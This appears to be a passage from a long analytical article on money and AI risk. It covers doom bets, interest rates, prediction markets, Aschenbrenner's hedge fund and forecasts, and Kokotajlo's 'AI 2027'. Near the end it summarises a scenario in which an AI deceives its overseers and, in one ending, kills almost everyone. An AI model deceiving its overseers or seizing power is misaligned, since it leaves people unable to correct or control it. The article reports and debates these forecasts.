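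Anthropic's revenue in 2025 was $4.58 billion, so neither sum was trivial. The label was a greater danger, because it could drive away other customers who do business with the government. In *AI #166*, thezvi noted that it was still in place at the end of April, when Google had just accepted the Pentagon's terms without being under the same threat. In November, Anthropic and the White House were still in court over the dispute.

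A firm seeking regulatory capture needs friends in government. Anthropic quarrelled with the only government that could have given it a protected market, months before it hoped to sell shares. Its stand won admirers and perhaps recruits, and the company was worth nearly three times as much in November as in February, but Amodei could not have counted on that when he refused.

These sacrifices concern who may use Claude and for what, so they don't answer the charge that the company is racing. The delay that Amodei announced at the end of November is more relevant. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He was also moving over 100 people from the early training of models to work on alignment, security and safeguards, with no date for their return, and that may prove the greater sacrifice. Investors seemed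 untroubled, and Tech Trenches noted that the shares rose about 7 per cent that morning, though index funds had to buy them that day whatever Amodei wrote.

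## Betting on the end of the world

Investors who bought Anthropic's shares can collect only if humanity survives. Anyone who bets on extinction and wins will have nobody to pay him and nothing to buy. In January 2017 Eliezer Yudkowsky made such a bet with Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University who finds the fear of AI fanciful. They got round the problem by having Caplan, the optimist, pay first.

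### The bet between Caplan and Yudkowsky

Caplan gave Yudkowsky $100. If AI has not ended the world by 1 January 2030, Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation. Yudkowsky wrote the terms, which Caplan published in *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky*, and set himself a strict standard. Caplan wins if any biological humans are still "running around on the surface of the Earth". He also wins if somebody deliberately uses an obedient AI to end the world.

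In financial terms, the bet is a loan. Doubling the money over 13 years, adjusted for inflation, amounts to a real interest rate of about 5.5 per cent a year. Caplan wrote that he was mainly betting on real interest rates staying below that level, because above it he could double his money without Yudkowsky. In the comments under Caplan (2017), the economist Scott Sumner asked how the arrangement differed from any other loan, since a mortgage would also go unpaid if the world ended. The only difference he could see was that two well-known people had put their predictions on record.

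The terms reveal less about Yudkowsky's beliefs than they seem to. If he had savings that earned 1 per cent above inflation and spent $100 of them in 2017, he would be about $114 poorer in 2030. If he took Caplan's $100 instead, he would be $200 poorer. Neither loss matters if the world has ended, so spending his own money is the better choice whatever he thinks of the odds. Only a person with no savings and no cheaper credit gains from Caplan's terms, and his decision to accept them then reflects his need for cash as well as his fear. If $100 today is worth the same to him as $114 in 2030, he should accept only if he puts the chance of extinction above 43 per cent. If he is behind with the rent and $100 today is worth the same to him as $250 in 2030, he should accept even if he expects no extinction.

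Caplan's acceptance is slightly more informative. A safe bond at 1 per cent would have given him the same $114, so the bet is better for him if Yudkowsky is more than 57 per cent likely to repay. But that probability depends on the risk of ordinary default as well as doom. One reader pointed out that the two are connected, because a borrower who expects the world to end has little reason to save for the repayment. Another thought the main uncertainty was whether anyone would remember to settle the bet.

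Yudkowsky, too, played down the bet, saying in the same comments that it did not necessarily represent "a strong epistemic stance". He explained that he had lost two bets of several thousand dollars in 2016, one on a Go match and one on Donald Trump's election, while Caplan kept winning his. He asked Caplan to bet on humanity's survival as a half-joking way to exploit Caplan's winning streak.

In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan (2026) announced that he had paid a second taker, Greg Colburn, $250. Caplan will get back $500, again adjusted for inflation, if the world is still here at the start of 2030. Doubling the money in less than four years amounts to interest of more than 19 per cent a year, about the rate on a credit card. Colburn could probably have borrowed at a lower rate, so the bet is better evidence that he wants to declare his belief than that he hopes to profit from it.

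Caplan also says he has never met a "doomer" who was borrowing heavily to enjoy the last years, and thinks they would if they took their own view seriously. That is a reasonable challenge to people who are nearly certain of doom, but most people who fear AI are not that certain. Evan Hubinger puts the risk at 10 per cent within a decade, which leaves him a 90 per cent chance of surviving to repay his debts. That risk comes to about 1 per cent a year, which should affect his borrowing about as much as a one-point fall in interest rates.

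### Doom, plenty and interest rates

Caplan describes another bet in *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*. He explains that Karnofsky expects AI to change the world economy dramatically but hasn't decided whether for good or ill. Karnofsky wins $5,000 if a dramatic change of either kind comes by the end of 2044. The economists Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued in a 2023 essay that the bond market offers much the same bet on a vast scale.

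Their argument starts from the reasons people save. People have little reason to save this year if they expect to be far richer next year, and none if they expect to be dead. In either case they save less and try to borrow more, so borrowers have to offer higher interest. Economists summarise this in the Ramsey rule, *r* = *ρ* + *σg*, where *r* is the real interest rate and *g* is the growth rate. *ρ* measures how much people discount the future, partly because they may not live to see it, and *σ* measures how strongly they prefer steady to uneven spending. With *ρ* at 1 per cent and *σ* at 1, growth of 2 per cent gives an interest rate of 3 per cent. If everyone were sure that AI would raise growth to 30 per cent, the rate would be 31 per cent.

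The risk of extinction raises *ρ*, the rate at which people discount the future. Suppose a woman thinks humanity has an even chance of dying out next year and expects her income to stay the same otherwise. If she borrows $10 at no interest, she will repay $5 on average. The interest rate would have to reach 100 per cent before she expected to repay as much as she borrowed.

In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) compared the yields on inflation-linked government bonds in America, Britain, Canada and Australia with growth over the following 10 to 20 years. Higher yields tended to come before faster growth. The sample is small because such bonds have existed for only a few decades, and the growth periods overlap. They found a similar link when they added inflation forecasts from 89 countries.

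Nobody has measured how interest rates respond to the risk of extinction, so the evidence for that half of the argument comes from studies of people who learn something new about how long they are likely to live. When a new AIDS treatment lengthened lives in Malawi, people saved more and spent more on education. People who find out early that they carry the gene for Huntington's disease, which usually kills by about 60, are 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. These studies support the reasoning about individuals, but they can't show what happens when everybody faces the same threat at once.

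Chow and colleagues then put published forecasts into a simple model. They assumed a yearly chance of transformative AI (AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did) that rises from 2 to 4 per cent, and used the FTX Future Fund's estimate of a 15 per cent chance of doom once it arrives. The model gave a 30-year real interest rate of 5.9 per cent, against 2.8 per cent with no prospect of such AI. The actual American rate at the end of 2022 was 1.6 per cent. Raising the chance of doom from 0 to 100 per cent increased the predicted rate only from 5.8 to 6.3 per cent. So the interest rate can at best show when investors expect transformative AI, and is almost no guide to whether they expect to survive it.

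In a Mercatus Center interview on 31 March 2026, *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI*, Halperin put the 30-year rate at 2.75 per cent, the highest in at least 20 years. He still thought this was far too low if the market expected what people in San Francisco expect. The rise seems to have had other causes too. In *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r∗?*, Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) added up the changes in estimates of the long-run real rate in the three days around each major AI release. Those estimates had risen by about one percentage point since 2020, but around the releases they fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 points.

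In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2026) found the same fall around 30 releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields dropped by more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities and stayed down for about six weeks. They fell most after releases that made forecasters expect general AI sooner, although in theory they should have risen. On a simple model, the average release led investors either to expect slightly slower growth or to think extreme outcomes less likely. The model could not distinguish between the two extremes, "doom" and "bliss", which Andrews and Farboodi (2025) had already shown in *Pricing Transformative AI* to have the same effect on prices. In both cases money loses all or nearly all of its value, because the dead cannot use it and people who can have anything they want barely need it.

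The simple model may be wrong about how the gains from AI would be shared. Caleb Maresca of New York University has built a model in which growth jumps from 2 to 11 per cent a year while the safe interest rate falls almost to zero, according to Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026). In models like this, most of the gains go to people who own risky assets. Workers who fear for their wages buy safe bonds, and their demand keeps yields down. Nicholas Decker, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025), objects that AI may create things worth saving for. Someone who expects to be able to buy medical treatment in 2045 that will give her twenty healthy years has a good reason to save now. The prospect of a disaster that ruins people without killing them would also make them save more, as Chow and colleagues concede.

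Low yields are therefore fair evidence that most investors don't expect explosive, widely shared growth within a decade or so, but they are poor evidence about the risk of extinction. Many savers have probably never thought about that risk, and a trader who has can't profit from the others' mistake if the world ends before they notice it.

### Cowen's question

Tyler Cowen, who got Bankman-Fried to discuss double-or-nothing bets, has long asked people who predict doom whether they are "short the market". To short a share is to borrow it and sell it, hoping to buy it back for less. In *A funny feature of the AI doomster argument* (Marginal Revolution, 2024), he rejected the usual answer that nobody can short the apocalypse. He argued that things would surely get worse before the end, and that a pessimist who had bet on that could give his winnings to the poor while there was still time. When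 some people told him that a deceptive AI would give no warning, he replied that they were then predicting that their own arguments would never persuade another investor.

In August 2026 Cowen gave more specific advice in Marginal Revolution's *Mistakes in financial economics*, which recommends spending $5,000 or $10,000 a year on out-of-the-money puts. A put is a right to sell at a fixed price. When that price is below today's, the put is out of the money, so it costs little and pays only after a large fall. A worrier could buy these and keep the rest of his savings in shares. Cowen suspects that hardly any worriers do so because, deep down, they don't think it will be "that bad after all".

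Cowen was answering the science writer Tom Chivers, who had said that he most expects AI to boost the economy enormously, which makes shorting a terrible idea. Chivers also sees a smaller chance of AI killing everyone, which makes shorting pointless. Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, reports that people who worry about AI safety have mostly given him optimistic investment advice. He followed their tip to buy Nvidia, and some of them also recommended calls, which pay if the market soars. According to Strange Loop Canon, "we bought Nvidia" is one of the two standard replies to Cowen, and the other is that nobody can trade on an event that can't be foreseen.

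A few people have bet on the theory about interest rates. Paul Christiano, the former OpenAI researcher, has written that he was short 30-year government bonds, according to Chow and colleagues. Bond prices fall when yields rise, by about 20 per cent per percentage point for very long bonds. Anyone who shorted them at the end of 2022 would have been well ahead by March 2026, before costs, but apparently for reasons largely unrelated to AI. Chow and colleagues also suggest borrowing at today's low rates to pay for safety research, which makes sense even if the end comes too suddenly for markets to react.

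### Why a fearful investor buys AI shares

An example with invented numbers shows why Chivers's position is coherent. An investor with $100 sees a 20 per cent chance of extinction, a 50 per cent chance that AI succeeds and an AI share rises from $100 to $250, and a 30 per cent chance that AI disappoints and the share falls to $40. The table shows how much money he would have left to spend in each case. If he bets against the share, he keeps his $100, receives another $100 from selling a borrowed share, and later has to buy a share to return to the lender.

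| Choice | Extinction (20%) | AI succeeds (50%) | AI disappoints (30%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy the AI share | $0 | $250 | $40 | $137 |
| Hold cash | $0 | $100 | $100 | $80 |
| Short the AI share | $0 | −$50 | $160 | $23 |

The extinction column is the same for every choice, so it can't help him choose. If he raises the chance of extinction to 60 per cent and keeps the other two chances in proportion, all three averages halve and the share still has the highest. Andrews and Farboodi prove more generally that the relative price of two assets that pay out on the same date depends only on what investors expect in the futures where money still matters. Fear of extinction is a reason to save less and spend more, but not to prefer cash to shares.

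This also answers Cowen's point about persuasion. Every trader in New York could accept his opponents' arguments without AI shares falling relative to anything else. Anthropic's shares rose 17 per cent above their offer price on their first day of trading. The Business Times' *The end might be nigh. Here, have some Anthropic shares* (2026) calls buying them "both perverse and sensible", because buyers profit if the fears are overblown and have nothing left to lose money on if the fears are right.

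Cowen has a better case against people who think that only a ban can save us. If they are right, humanity survives mostly in futures where governments stopped the laboratories and AI shares crashed. If the share has an 80 per cent chance of being worth $40 and a 20 per cent chance of being worth $250, given survival, it is worth $82 on average and cash is better. Cowen's puts would pay well if a ban came, so Yudkowsky, who wants AI research to stop indefinitely, has a much stronger reason to buy them than Chivers does. He might still decline if he thinks a ban very unlikely, since the puts would then usually expire worthless.

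Investors can buy the shares without wanting the catastrophe. If they died with everyone else, they would lose their portfolios along with their lives, so they would be glad if the risk disappeared. Bankman-Fried said he would gamble with everybody's survival for a good enough prize, whereas a small shareholder hardly changes the existing risk.

But a shareholder does gain from speed. If slowing down would make AI safer and its makers less profitable, he would lose money while everyone alive would benefit. This hardly matters for someone with ten shares, but it matters more for a founder, a large donor or a fund manager such as Leopold Aschenbrenner, because other people listen to their views on how fast AI should go. It also matters how people buy, because the money investors paid in Anthropic's flotation went to the company and its selling shareholders, while someone who buys on the Nasdaq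 today pays another investor.

Cowen's puts create the opposite incentive, because their owner profits if a disaster wrecks the market and he survives. Nobody would start a disaster to profit from $10,000 worth of options, but a bet becomes dangerous when the winnings are large and the bettor has some control over the outcome.

### Markets in war and nuclear explosions

On a prediction market, traders buy contracts that pay $1 if some event happens and nothing if it doesn't. A price of 20 cents means traders put the chance at roughly 20 per cent. On 3 March 2026 Polymarket, one of the largest such exchanges, took bets for a few hours on when a nuclear weapon would next go off. The Block's *Polymarket removes nuclear detonation market after backlash* (2026) put the trading at $650,000 or more, and 404 Media's *Polymarket Pulls Bet on Nuclear Detonation in 2026* put it at close to $1 million.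 Polymarket then removed the market and all record of it, although many of its old markets remain on the site.

Unlike a market on human extinction, this one could pay out, because a single nuclear explosion would leave most traders alive. Its price would still have been a poor guide to the risk of all-out nuclear war, since few winning traders would survive to collect their money.

Someone who holds *N* contracts and raises the chance of the event by *d* gains *N* × *d* dollars on average. With 100,000 contracts and the power to raise the chance from 5 to 55 per cent, she gains $50,000. She has a financial motive to act if that gain outweighs her expenses and the risk of prison. People whose contracts pay if the event does not happen have the opposite motive. They gain by preventing it, which may be welcome, or by hiding it until the market has closed. A market on accidents at an AI laboratory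 would tempt the laboratory's engineers both to cause accidents and to hide them.

By this test the nuclear market was distasteful but unlikely to cause a war. The few people who can order a nuclear strike would not do it for a share of $1 million. The greater worry, which critics raised at the time, was that people with secret information could profit from the market. An officer who knows the date of an attack can profit without controlling it, and his bet may warn the enemy. In January 2026 a Polymarket account made about $400,000 by betting, shortly before American forces seized Nicolás Maduro, that he would lose power in Venezuela.

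The outcomes of bets on smaller events are easier to influence. Rogelberg (2026) reported in *Polymarket apologizes after letting users bet on downed U.S. pilots in Iran* that in April 2026, during the war with Iran, Polymarket took down a market on American airmen whose aircraft had come down there and said that it "should not have been posted". The fate of one or two men can depend on a single informer. Bettors can also try to change the evidence used to settle a bet. In March 2026, Emanuel Fabian, military correspondent of *The Times of Israel*, wrote that gamblers had threatened him to make him change a report on where an Iranian missile had landed, because a market depended on it.

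The Pentagon had learned in 2003 how such markets look to the public. Its research agency, DARPA, was preparing the Policy Analysis Market, where traders would bet on political and military events in the Middle East. The economist Robin Hanson, who later started the blog Overcoming Bias, helped to design it, hoping that prices would pool scattered knowledge better than committees of analysts. On 28 July two senators, Ron Wyden and Byron Dorgan, denounced it as a market in terrorism and assassination. The project's website had used the killing of Yasser Arafat as an example. The Pentagon cancelled the market the next day, before anyone had traded.

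Hanson argued that the stakes would have been far too small to tempt a terrorist, who could make much more by shorting airline shares. Investigators had looked for such trades after the attacks of September 2001, and the official commission traced the suspicious ones to investors with no connection to al-Qaeda. Hanson's defence works for a market with tiny stakes, but not for Polymarket, where people can win hundreds of thousands of dollars on a single event.

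American law allows the Commodity Futures Trading Commission to forbid contracts on war, terrorism and assassination, and the Commission's rules bar them from the exchanges it supervises. But Polymarket's main exchange is offshore. A 2022 settlement required Polymarket to keep Americans out. In 2025 it bought a licensed American exchange and the Commission let it back into the American market, while the war markets stayed on the offshore site. Early in 2026 the Commission's new chairman withdrew a 2024 proposal for wider bans and began work on new rules.

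Kalshi, a licensed rival, tried to remove the motive through its contract wording. When an air strike killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, on 28 February 2026, Kalshi settled its market on his departure at the last price before his death, so that nobody would profit from the killing. Many customers who had bet on his fall were furious. Representative Ritchie Torres responded to the Maduro bets with a bill to bar officials from trading on what they learn at work. Such a ban would be hard to enforce on an offshore exchange where many customers are identified only by their cryptocurrency wallets.

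## Leopold Aschenbrenner: a forecaster with a fund that bets on his forecast

Leopold Aschenbrenner has bet far more on the future of AI than any Polymarket gambler, and he published his reasons before investing most of the money. He grew up in Germany, graduated top of his class at Columbia at 19, worked for Bankman-Fried's Future Fund, then joined Sutskever and Leike's superintelligence team at OpenAI. OpenAI fired him in April 2024 over an alleged leak. According to The Decoder's *Aschenbrenner's AI thesis could be correct, his timing and leverage were not*, he says that he had only shared a largely harmless document with three outside researchers, and that he had earlier pointed out gaps in OpenAI's security.

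Two months later he published *Situational Awareness* (Aschenbrenner, 2024), a 165-page essay on the decade ahead. That day, in an interview, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel about the investment firm he was already starting. Lawfare pointed out at the time that he was raising millions of dollars on the essay's thesis.

### Counting to 2027

Aschenbrenner made his forecast by extending lines on a graph. In the chapter *From GPT-4 to AGI*, he measured progress in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. The computing power used to train the largest models had been growing roughly threefold a year, or about half an order of magnitude. Better algorithms had been cutting the computing needed for a given result at about the same rate. He multiplied the two to get "effective compute". He also expected gains from "unhobbling", his term for giving a model the tools and training to use abilities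 it already has, so that a chatbot becomes an agent able to work through a task alone.

Aschenbrenner thought GPT-2, released in 2019, was about as capable as a preschooler, and GPT-4, released four years later, about as capable as a clever high-school student. He expected effective compute to grow another 100,000-fold by the end of 2027 and to produce a second jump of the same size. He therefore found it "strikingly plausible" that models would be doing the work of AI researchers by then. Hundreds of millions of copies could then make a decade of algorithmic progress in a year or less, and he expected superintelligence by 2030.

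Two trends of half an order of magnitude a year give a 10,000-fold increase over four years. To reach 100,000-fold, at least one of them has to speed up, which could happen if somebody builds a training cluster for $100 billion or more. Aschenbrenner considered that plausible. A larger doubt is whether equal steps in computing produce equal steps in usefulness. He admitted that comparing models with schoolchildren is a loose way to measure this. He also acknowledged that the laboratories were running out of internet text to train on, but trusted them to find a way round it.

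So far the forecast has held up fairly well. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades eight of his main predictions and finds three on track, one clearly wrong and the rest undecided. *How did Leopold do* (2026) names revenue as his clearest miss, because he expected an AI company to reach annualized revenue of $100 billion by mid-2026 and the best figure in March was $60 billion. Claude did most of the checking for that review, which is a slight conflict of interest because its maker, Anthropic, is the largest private holding in Aschenbrenner's fund. METR's finding that AI has nearly doubled Anthropic's pace is better support, because he described that mechanism two years earlier. But the models still need people for the most important contributions, and the date he forecast is a year away.

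### Spies and a government project

In *Lock Down the Labs* he warned that the laboratories guarded their work about as well as an ordinary start-up. A finished model is a large file of numbers, called its weights, and anyone who copies the file has the model. The ideas behind new training methods are even easier to steal, since an employee can explain one over the phone. He predicted that within 12 to 24 months American laboratories would leak the key breakthroughs for AGI to the Chinese Communist Party. He wrote that strict security might slow a laboratory by 10 per cent, and that none would accept the delay while its rivals didn't. But he argued that the country would be better off accepting the delay to keep its secrets.

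*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) goes further and says that all the frontier laboratories have "almost certainly" been penetrated already. Outsiders can't confirm that judgement because it concerns secret activity, but they can check the prediction that the scorecard marks as wrong. Aschenbrenner expected openly published models to fall a couple of years behind the best closed ones, and they have stayed closer than that. Securing the laboratories does less to preserve a lead if China can download a model nearly as good, or publish one itself.

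Aschenbrenner thought that private companies could not solve the security problem. In the chapter *The Project* he predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the American government would in some form take charge of building AGI. The laboratories would merge more or less voluntarily, Congress would spend trillions on chips and power, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. He did not want a chief executive to hold what he regarded as the most powerful weapon ever made. He described his main claim as "not normative, but descriptive", yet he also recommended the project, calling it the only sane option and wanting it to start early.

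The idea had circulated in Silicon Valley for years, and *America's Superintelligence Project* credits his essay with bringing it to a wider public. In November 2024 a congressional commission recommended a "Manhattan Project" for AGI. The timing doesn't prove that he persuaded the commission. Two years later, Washington has not merged the laboratories.

### Does the call for a lead feed the race?

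Critics say he is encouraging the contest he describes. *Against Aschenbrenner*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, draws on research into why great powers fail to deal with threats to humanity as a whole. It criticizes him for putting national security first, much as those powers did, giving too little thought to a pause, and being too gloomy about international cooperation.

Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and two co-authors made a more practical objection in March 2025. They warned that China might attack an American superintelligence project before it succeeded, and that the commission's plan "assumes that rivals will acquiesce to an enduring imbalance or omnicide", as Semafor's *Tech leaders warn against ‘Manhattan Project’ race for AI superintelligence* (2025) reports. They expected countries to deter one another by threatening to sabotage any such project. Experts at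 RAND, a research institute, doubted this would work, because software is hard to monitor and a project spread over many data centres is hard to disable.

Aschenbrenner had already acknowledged the danger in *The Free World Must Prevail*, where he wrote that the incentives to strike first would be "tremendous", since each side would want to disable the other's computers before the gap became permanent. His answer is that America should be so far ahead that an attack is hopeless. But China would have the strongest reason to attack while it was falling behind and an attack could still succeed.

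He defends racing on the grounds that a large lead would give America time to work on safety. With a lead of two months, it would have to rush through the most dangerous stage for fear of China, but with two years it could stop for six months halfway or devote much of its computing to safety research. He dismisses a treaty as "fanciful". He argues that the arms treaties of the 1980s held because both sides kept thousands of nuclear weapons and neither could gain much by cheating, whereas a few months of secret work on superintelligence might give one side a decisive advantage. Under his plan, once China saw that it had lost, America would offer to share the benefits and leave China alone in return for rules on safety and the spread of weapons.

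In the Armstrong race model, safety equals the lead divided by the enmity, so Aschenbrenner is right that a longer lead helps. But he also tells Americans in his essay that freedom will not survive a Chinese victory, which raises the enmity. If the lead is 0.2 and the enmity 0.5, safety is 0.4. If his warnings increase the lead to 0.3 but raise the enmity to 1, safety falls to 0.3. China may also speed up in response, in which case the lead doesn't grow. He thought in 2024 that Beijing had probably not yet grasped the importance of AGI, and called this the "saving grace" for security, but officials there could read his essay too.

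The offer at the end has a weakness, since China would have to rely on a promise of non-interference from a country that, by his account, could break it without consequences. His best reply is that the alternatives also depend on trust, and that a treaty requires it earlier.

### From $100 million to $40 billion and back

Aschenbrenner had never invested professionally when he opened his fund, also called Situational Awareness, in late 2024. He says it started with a little over $100 million, according to Freedom Bunker's *After Losing 65%, Leopold Aschenbrenner Pens 167-Page Letter Predicting Worthless Nvidia* (2026), a mocking article that quotes his latest letter to investors at length. A figure of about $225 million also circulates. His backers included Patrick and John Collison, the founders of the payments company Stripe. PYMNTS's *Ex-OpenAI Prodigy Turns $1.5B Hedge Fund Into AI Bet*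 reports that the fund gained 47 per cent after fees in the first half of 2025, against 6 per cent for the S&P 500 index of large American companies.

He invested in what he thought the builders of AI would run short of. The fund held power suppliers, companies that rent out data centres (several of them former bitcoin miners), and makers of memory chips. He bought shares in the Korean memory maker SK Hynix at about 180,000 won each, and the price rose to 2.9 million. He also took a stake in Anthropic in early 2025, at a valuation of about $60 billion, and it was worth nearly 15 times as much at the flotation price. He offset these holdings by shorting software and outsourcing firms that he expected AI to replace.

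The fund began 2026 with just over $4 billion and had about $40 billion by the end of June, or $45 billion according to press reports. Its investments had gained 439 per cent, which would turn $4 billion into about $22 billion, so the rest must have come from new deposits and the profits on them. The fund lost 67 per cent in July.

| End of period in 2026 | Change since the row above | Value of $100 invested on 1 January |
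|---|---|---|
| June | +439% | $539 |
| July | −67% | $178 |
| September | about +6% | $189 |

The fund lost 65 per cent over the whole third quarter but gained 88.5 per cent over the year to September. IBTimes UK's *AI Hedge Fund Lost 65% in One Quarter* (2026) does the same calculation and attributes the small remaining difference to rounding. Both figures can be true because they apply to different amounts. The 65 per cent came off $539, a loss of $350, or three and a half times the original $100 investment. Only people who had been in the fund since New Year were 88.5 per cent ahead. Someone who joined at the end of June had $35 left of every $100 and needed a gain of 186 per cent to recover.

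By 22 July the fund was down 31 per cent for the month, before fees. Two days later Aschenbrenner wrote to clients that it was "a particularly good time to add funds", according to Freedom Bunker's *How Merciless The Market Is* (2026).

### How borrowing forced the sale

At the start of July the fund had $160 of shares and $100 of short positions for every $100 of its investors' money. Suppose the shares it owned fell by 25 per cent and the shares it had shorted rose by 10 per cent. It would lose $40 on the shares it owned and $10 on the short positions, leaving $50 of capital to support positions worth $230. The ratio of its positions to its capital would have risen from 2.6 to 4.6. If its banks required capital equal to a quarter of those positions, it would have to close $30 worth at once, whatever the prices. If it closed nothing and the same percentage moves happened again, it would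 have $9 left, while someone who had owned $100 of the falling shares would still have $56.

The real moves were larger. SK Hynix and the Japanese memory maker Kioxia fell by 55 to 65 per cent. A short position in their American competitor Micron should have offset some of the loss, but Micron fell by only about 30 per cent. Many of the software and outsourcing shares that the fund had bet against rose by 30 to 50 per cent. In a letter quoted in Financial Express' *‘Very expensive scars’*, Aschenbrenner compared the last days to a bank run, because as the fund weakened, the shares that people associated with it came under growing pressure.

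On the night of 29 July the fund sold about $16 billion of shares in a single trade, according to Mint's *From Nvidia to gold*. The buyer was reportedly Citadel, Ken Griffin's investment firm. The fund also closed all its short positions and paid off its loans. The press reported that it had sold nearly all its listed shares, but Aschenbrenner wrote in his letter that it had sold half. It kept its stake in Anthropic, which was still private and which it could not easily have sold. Some of the shares it sold recovered soon afterwards.

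Aschenbrenner now says that a properly built fund would still have lost more than 50 per cent in July. That would have left about $50 of every $100, compared with $33 after a 67 per cent loss. He could be right about AI and still lose most of his clients' money because he had staked too much on a good bet, a mistake the Kelly rule is meant to prevent.

### What the filings count

Reports of the fund's size often confuse its assets under management with the total on its Form 13F. Assets under management are what the investors' money is worth, including private stakes and cash. Form 13F is a quarterly list of American-listed holdings that large investors file with the securities regulator. It leaves out short positions, private companies and most foreign shares, so it did not include SK Hynix in Seoul or Anthropic before its flotation. It also counts options, even puts, at the value of the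 shares they refer to, though an option may cost a small fraction of that.

The fund's 13F total fell 92 per cent, from $20.24 billion in June to $1.58 billion in September. Two-thirds of the September figure was call options, which are rights to buy at a fixed price. The largest, on the power company Bloom Energy, counted for $389 million. Singh (2026), in *AI hedge fund back in market after near-collapse, bets on tech stocks*, rightly warns against treating the total as the fund's assets, which were around $10 billion after the crash and were mostly private holdings.

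The filing also shows the fund's holdings only as of 30 September. All of them fell in the following weeks, and the largest, a computing company called SharonAI, lost 58 per cent in October alone. Nobody outside the fund knows which positions it still had by then. The gain of 88.5 per cent covers a period that ended just before those declines.

### Is an investor's forecast worth more or less?

In his November letter, Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence in 2028, two years earlier than he predicted in his essay. He thinks Anthropic's revenue could reach an annual rate of $1.2 trillion by the end of 2027, or $420 billion under heavy restrictions. Analysts expect about $130 billion for 2027, but that is full-year revenue, which is lower than the year-end rate when a company is growing fast.

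Aschenbrenner gains when people believe him. Hindustan Times' *Leopold Aschenbrenner’s letter is wacky—and important* reports that shares in SharonAI rose by more than 50 per cent after the letter circulated. If the fund still held all the shares it had listed in September, and their price had not moved much between mid-November and the letter, the rise was worth about $80 million to it. Other AI shares were recovering at the time, so the letter may not explain the whole rise.

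The stake matters more for what he might say next. If he decided that progress had stalled and announced it, the price of his holdings would fall before he could sell them, and his clients would lose money. He has a duty to those clients, so he would have to sell before telling his readers that he had changed his mind.

But he also loses money when he is wrong, which most commentators don't. He told investors in July that nearly all his personal wealth was in the fund, so he lost most of it along with theirs. Fund managers usually keep a share of the profits from good years and don't return it after bad ones, which offsets some of their losses, but he probably wouldn't have left so much in the fund if he doubted his forecast. He says in *Parting Thoughts*, the essay's last chapter, that he put everything he had, plus borrowed money, into Nvidia in early 2023. That was more than a year before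 he had a fund to promote.

His stake is good evidence that he believes the forecast but fairly weak evidence that it is true. The fund's results test a narrower claim, because memory chips can become scarce without AGI and AI shares can crash even if AGI is coming. The gains of early 2026 showed that spending on AI was growing faster than other investors had expected. The events of July showed little except that he had borrowed too much.

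The essay opposes a pause and calls for building power plants and computing clusters on a huge scale, and Aschenbrenner's fund bought companies that would profit from both. He gives a 10 per cent chance that governments shut AI down after a catastrophe, in which case he thinks shares could fall by 80 per cent. On those figures, every ten points added to the chance of a ban would cut the expected value of a portfolio of AI shares by about 8 per cent. He also expects three years' worth of progress in 2027 and thinks share prices reflect only about half a year's worth, so even if a slowdown reduced the three years' worth to two, progress would still exceed what the prices reflect. The fund therefore gives him a strong reason to oppose a halt but little reason to oppose the pacing that Amodei wants.

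His wife is Amodei's chief of staff, which gives him a family connection to Anthropic too. According to the letter, they never discuss confidential information, and his trades in Anthropic shares now need advance clearance. He also disclosed that the securities regulator has been asking about July.

The fund's new rule is "Volatility, yes; existential risk, even if we are totally wrong, never." Sen reports in *Situational Awareness Lost 65% in Q3* that Aschenbrenner plans to borrow again eventually, though less than before. Applied to humanity, the rule would seem to forbid a race to build machines that nobody yet knows how to control. He would presumably answer that a fund can escape its risk by selling, whereas America can't escape the risk from China's AI by giving up its own. On that view, both racing and holding back carry existential risk, and the case for racing depends on whether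 he is right that a treaty is impossible.

### Kokotajlo and "AI 2027"

Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in the same month as Aschenbrenner. The company asked departing staff to promise never to criticise it, or lose shares they had already earned. He refused, risking millions of dollars, as Patel notes in *2027 Intelligence Explosion*. After the press revealed the terms that May, OpenAI dropped them and said it would not take anyone's shares, so he seems not to have lost the money, though he could not have known that when he refused. Kokotajlo was willing to lose money to stay free to criticise OpenAI, whereas Aschenbrenner set up a fund that profits if his forecast comes true. If Kokotajlo still has the shares, though, he also gains when OpenAI prospers.

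In April 2025 Kokotajlo, the blogger Scott Alexander and three others published "AI 2027", a month-by-month story in which AI takes over the work of AI research during 2027 and superintelligence soon follows. Alexander told Patel that such forecasts usually end in total humiliation. Kokotajlo's own central estimate was already 2028 when the story came out. He moved it to around 2030 later that year, as progress looked slower than the story required. In April 2026 he and his colleagues brought their dates forward again, after estimating that the length of the tasks AI can complete was doubling about every four months.

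The revisions drew some ridicule, especially because the title contains a year, but readers should want a forecaster to revise. Kokotajlo could publish the later date without first selling anything. He still has an interest in the forecast, because his non-profit, the AI Futures Project, depends on donors who fear AI and might give less if the danger seemed decades away.

Critics make the same complaint about "AI 2027" as about Aschenbrenner's essay, that it leads officials to see a race with China as inevitable. In the story, Chinese spies steal an American model, and the American company's lead shrinks to a few months. Vice-president JD Vance said in May 2025 that he had read it. When his interviewer raised the idea of a pause, he asked whether China would pause too. His response shows how easily a reader can accept the race and pass over the story's ending, though one remark can't show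 that the story changed his mind.

"AI 2027" presents its story as a prediction rather than a recommendation. It has two endings, and in the one where the Americans race on, their own AI kills almost everyone by 2030. So it agrees with Aschenbrenner that a lead of a few months is too short for safety. He wants to lengthen the lead, and he trusts whoever holds it to slow down when it matters. In the fatal ending, the people in charge see evidence that their AI may be deceiving them, but they keep going because China is close behind.

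## Peter Thiel and Marc Andreessen: fear of technology as the greater danger

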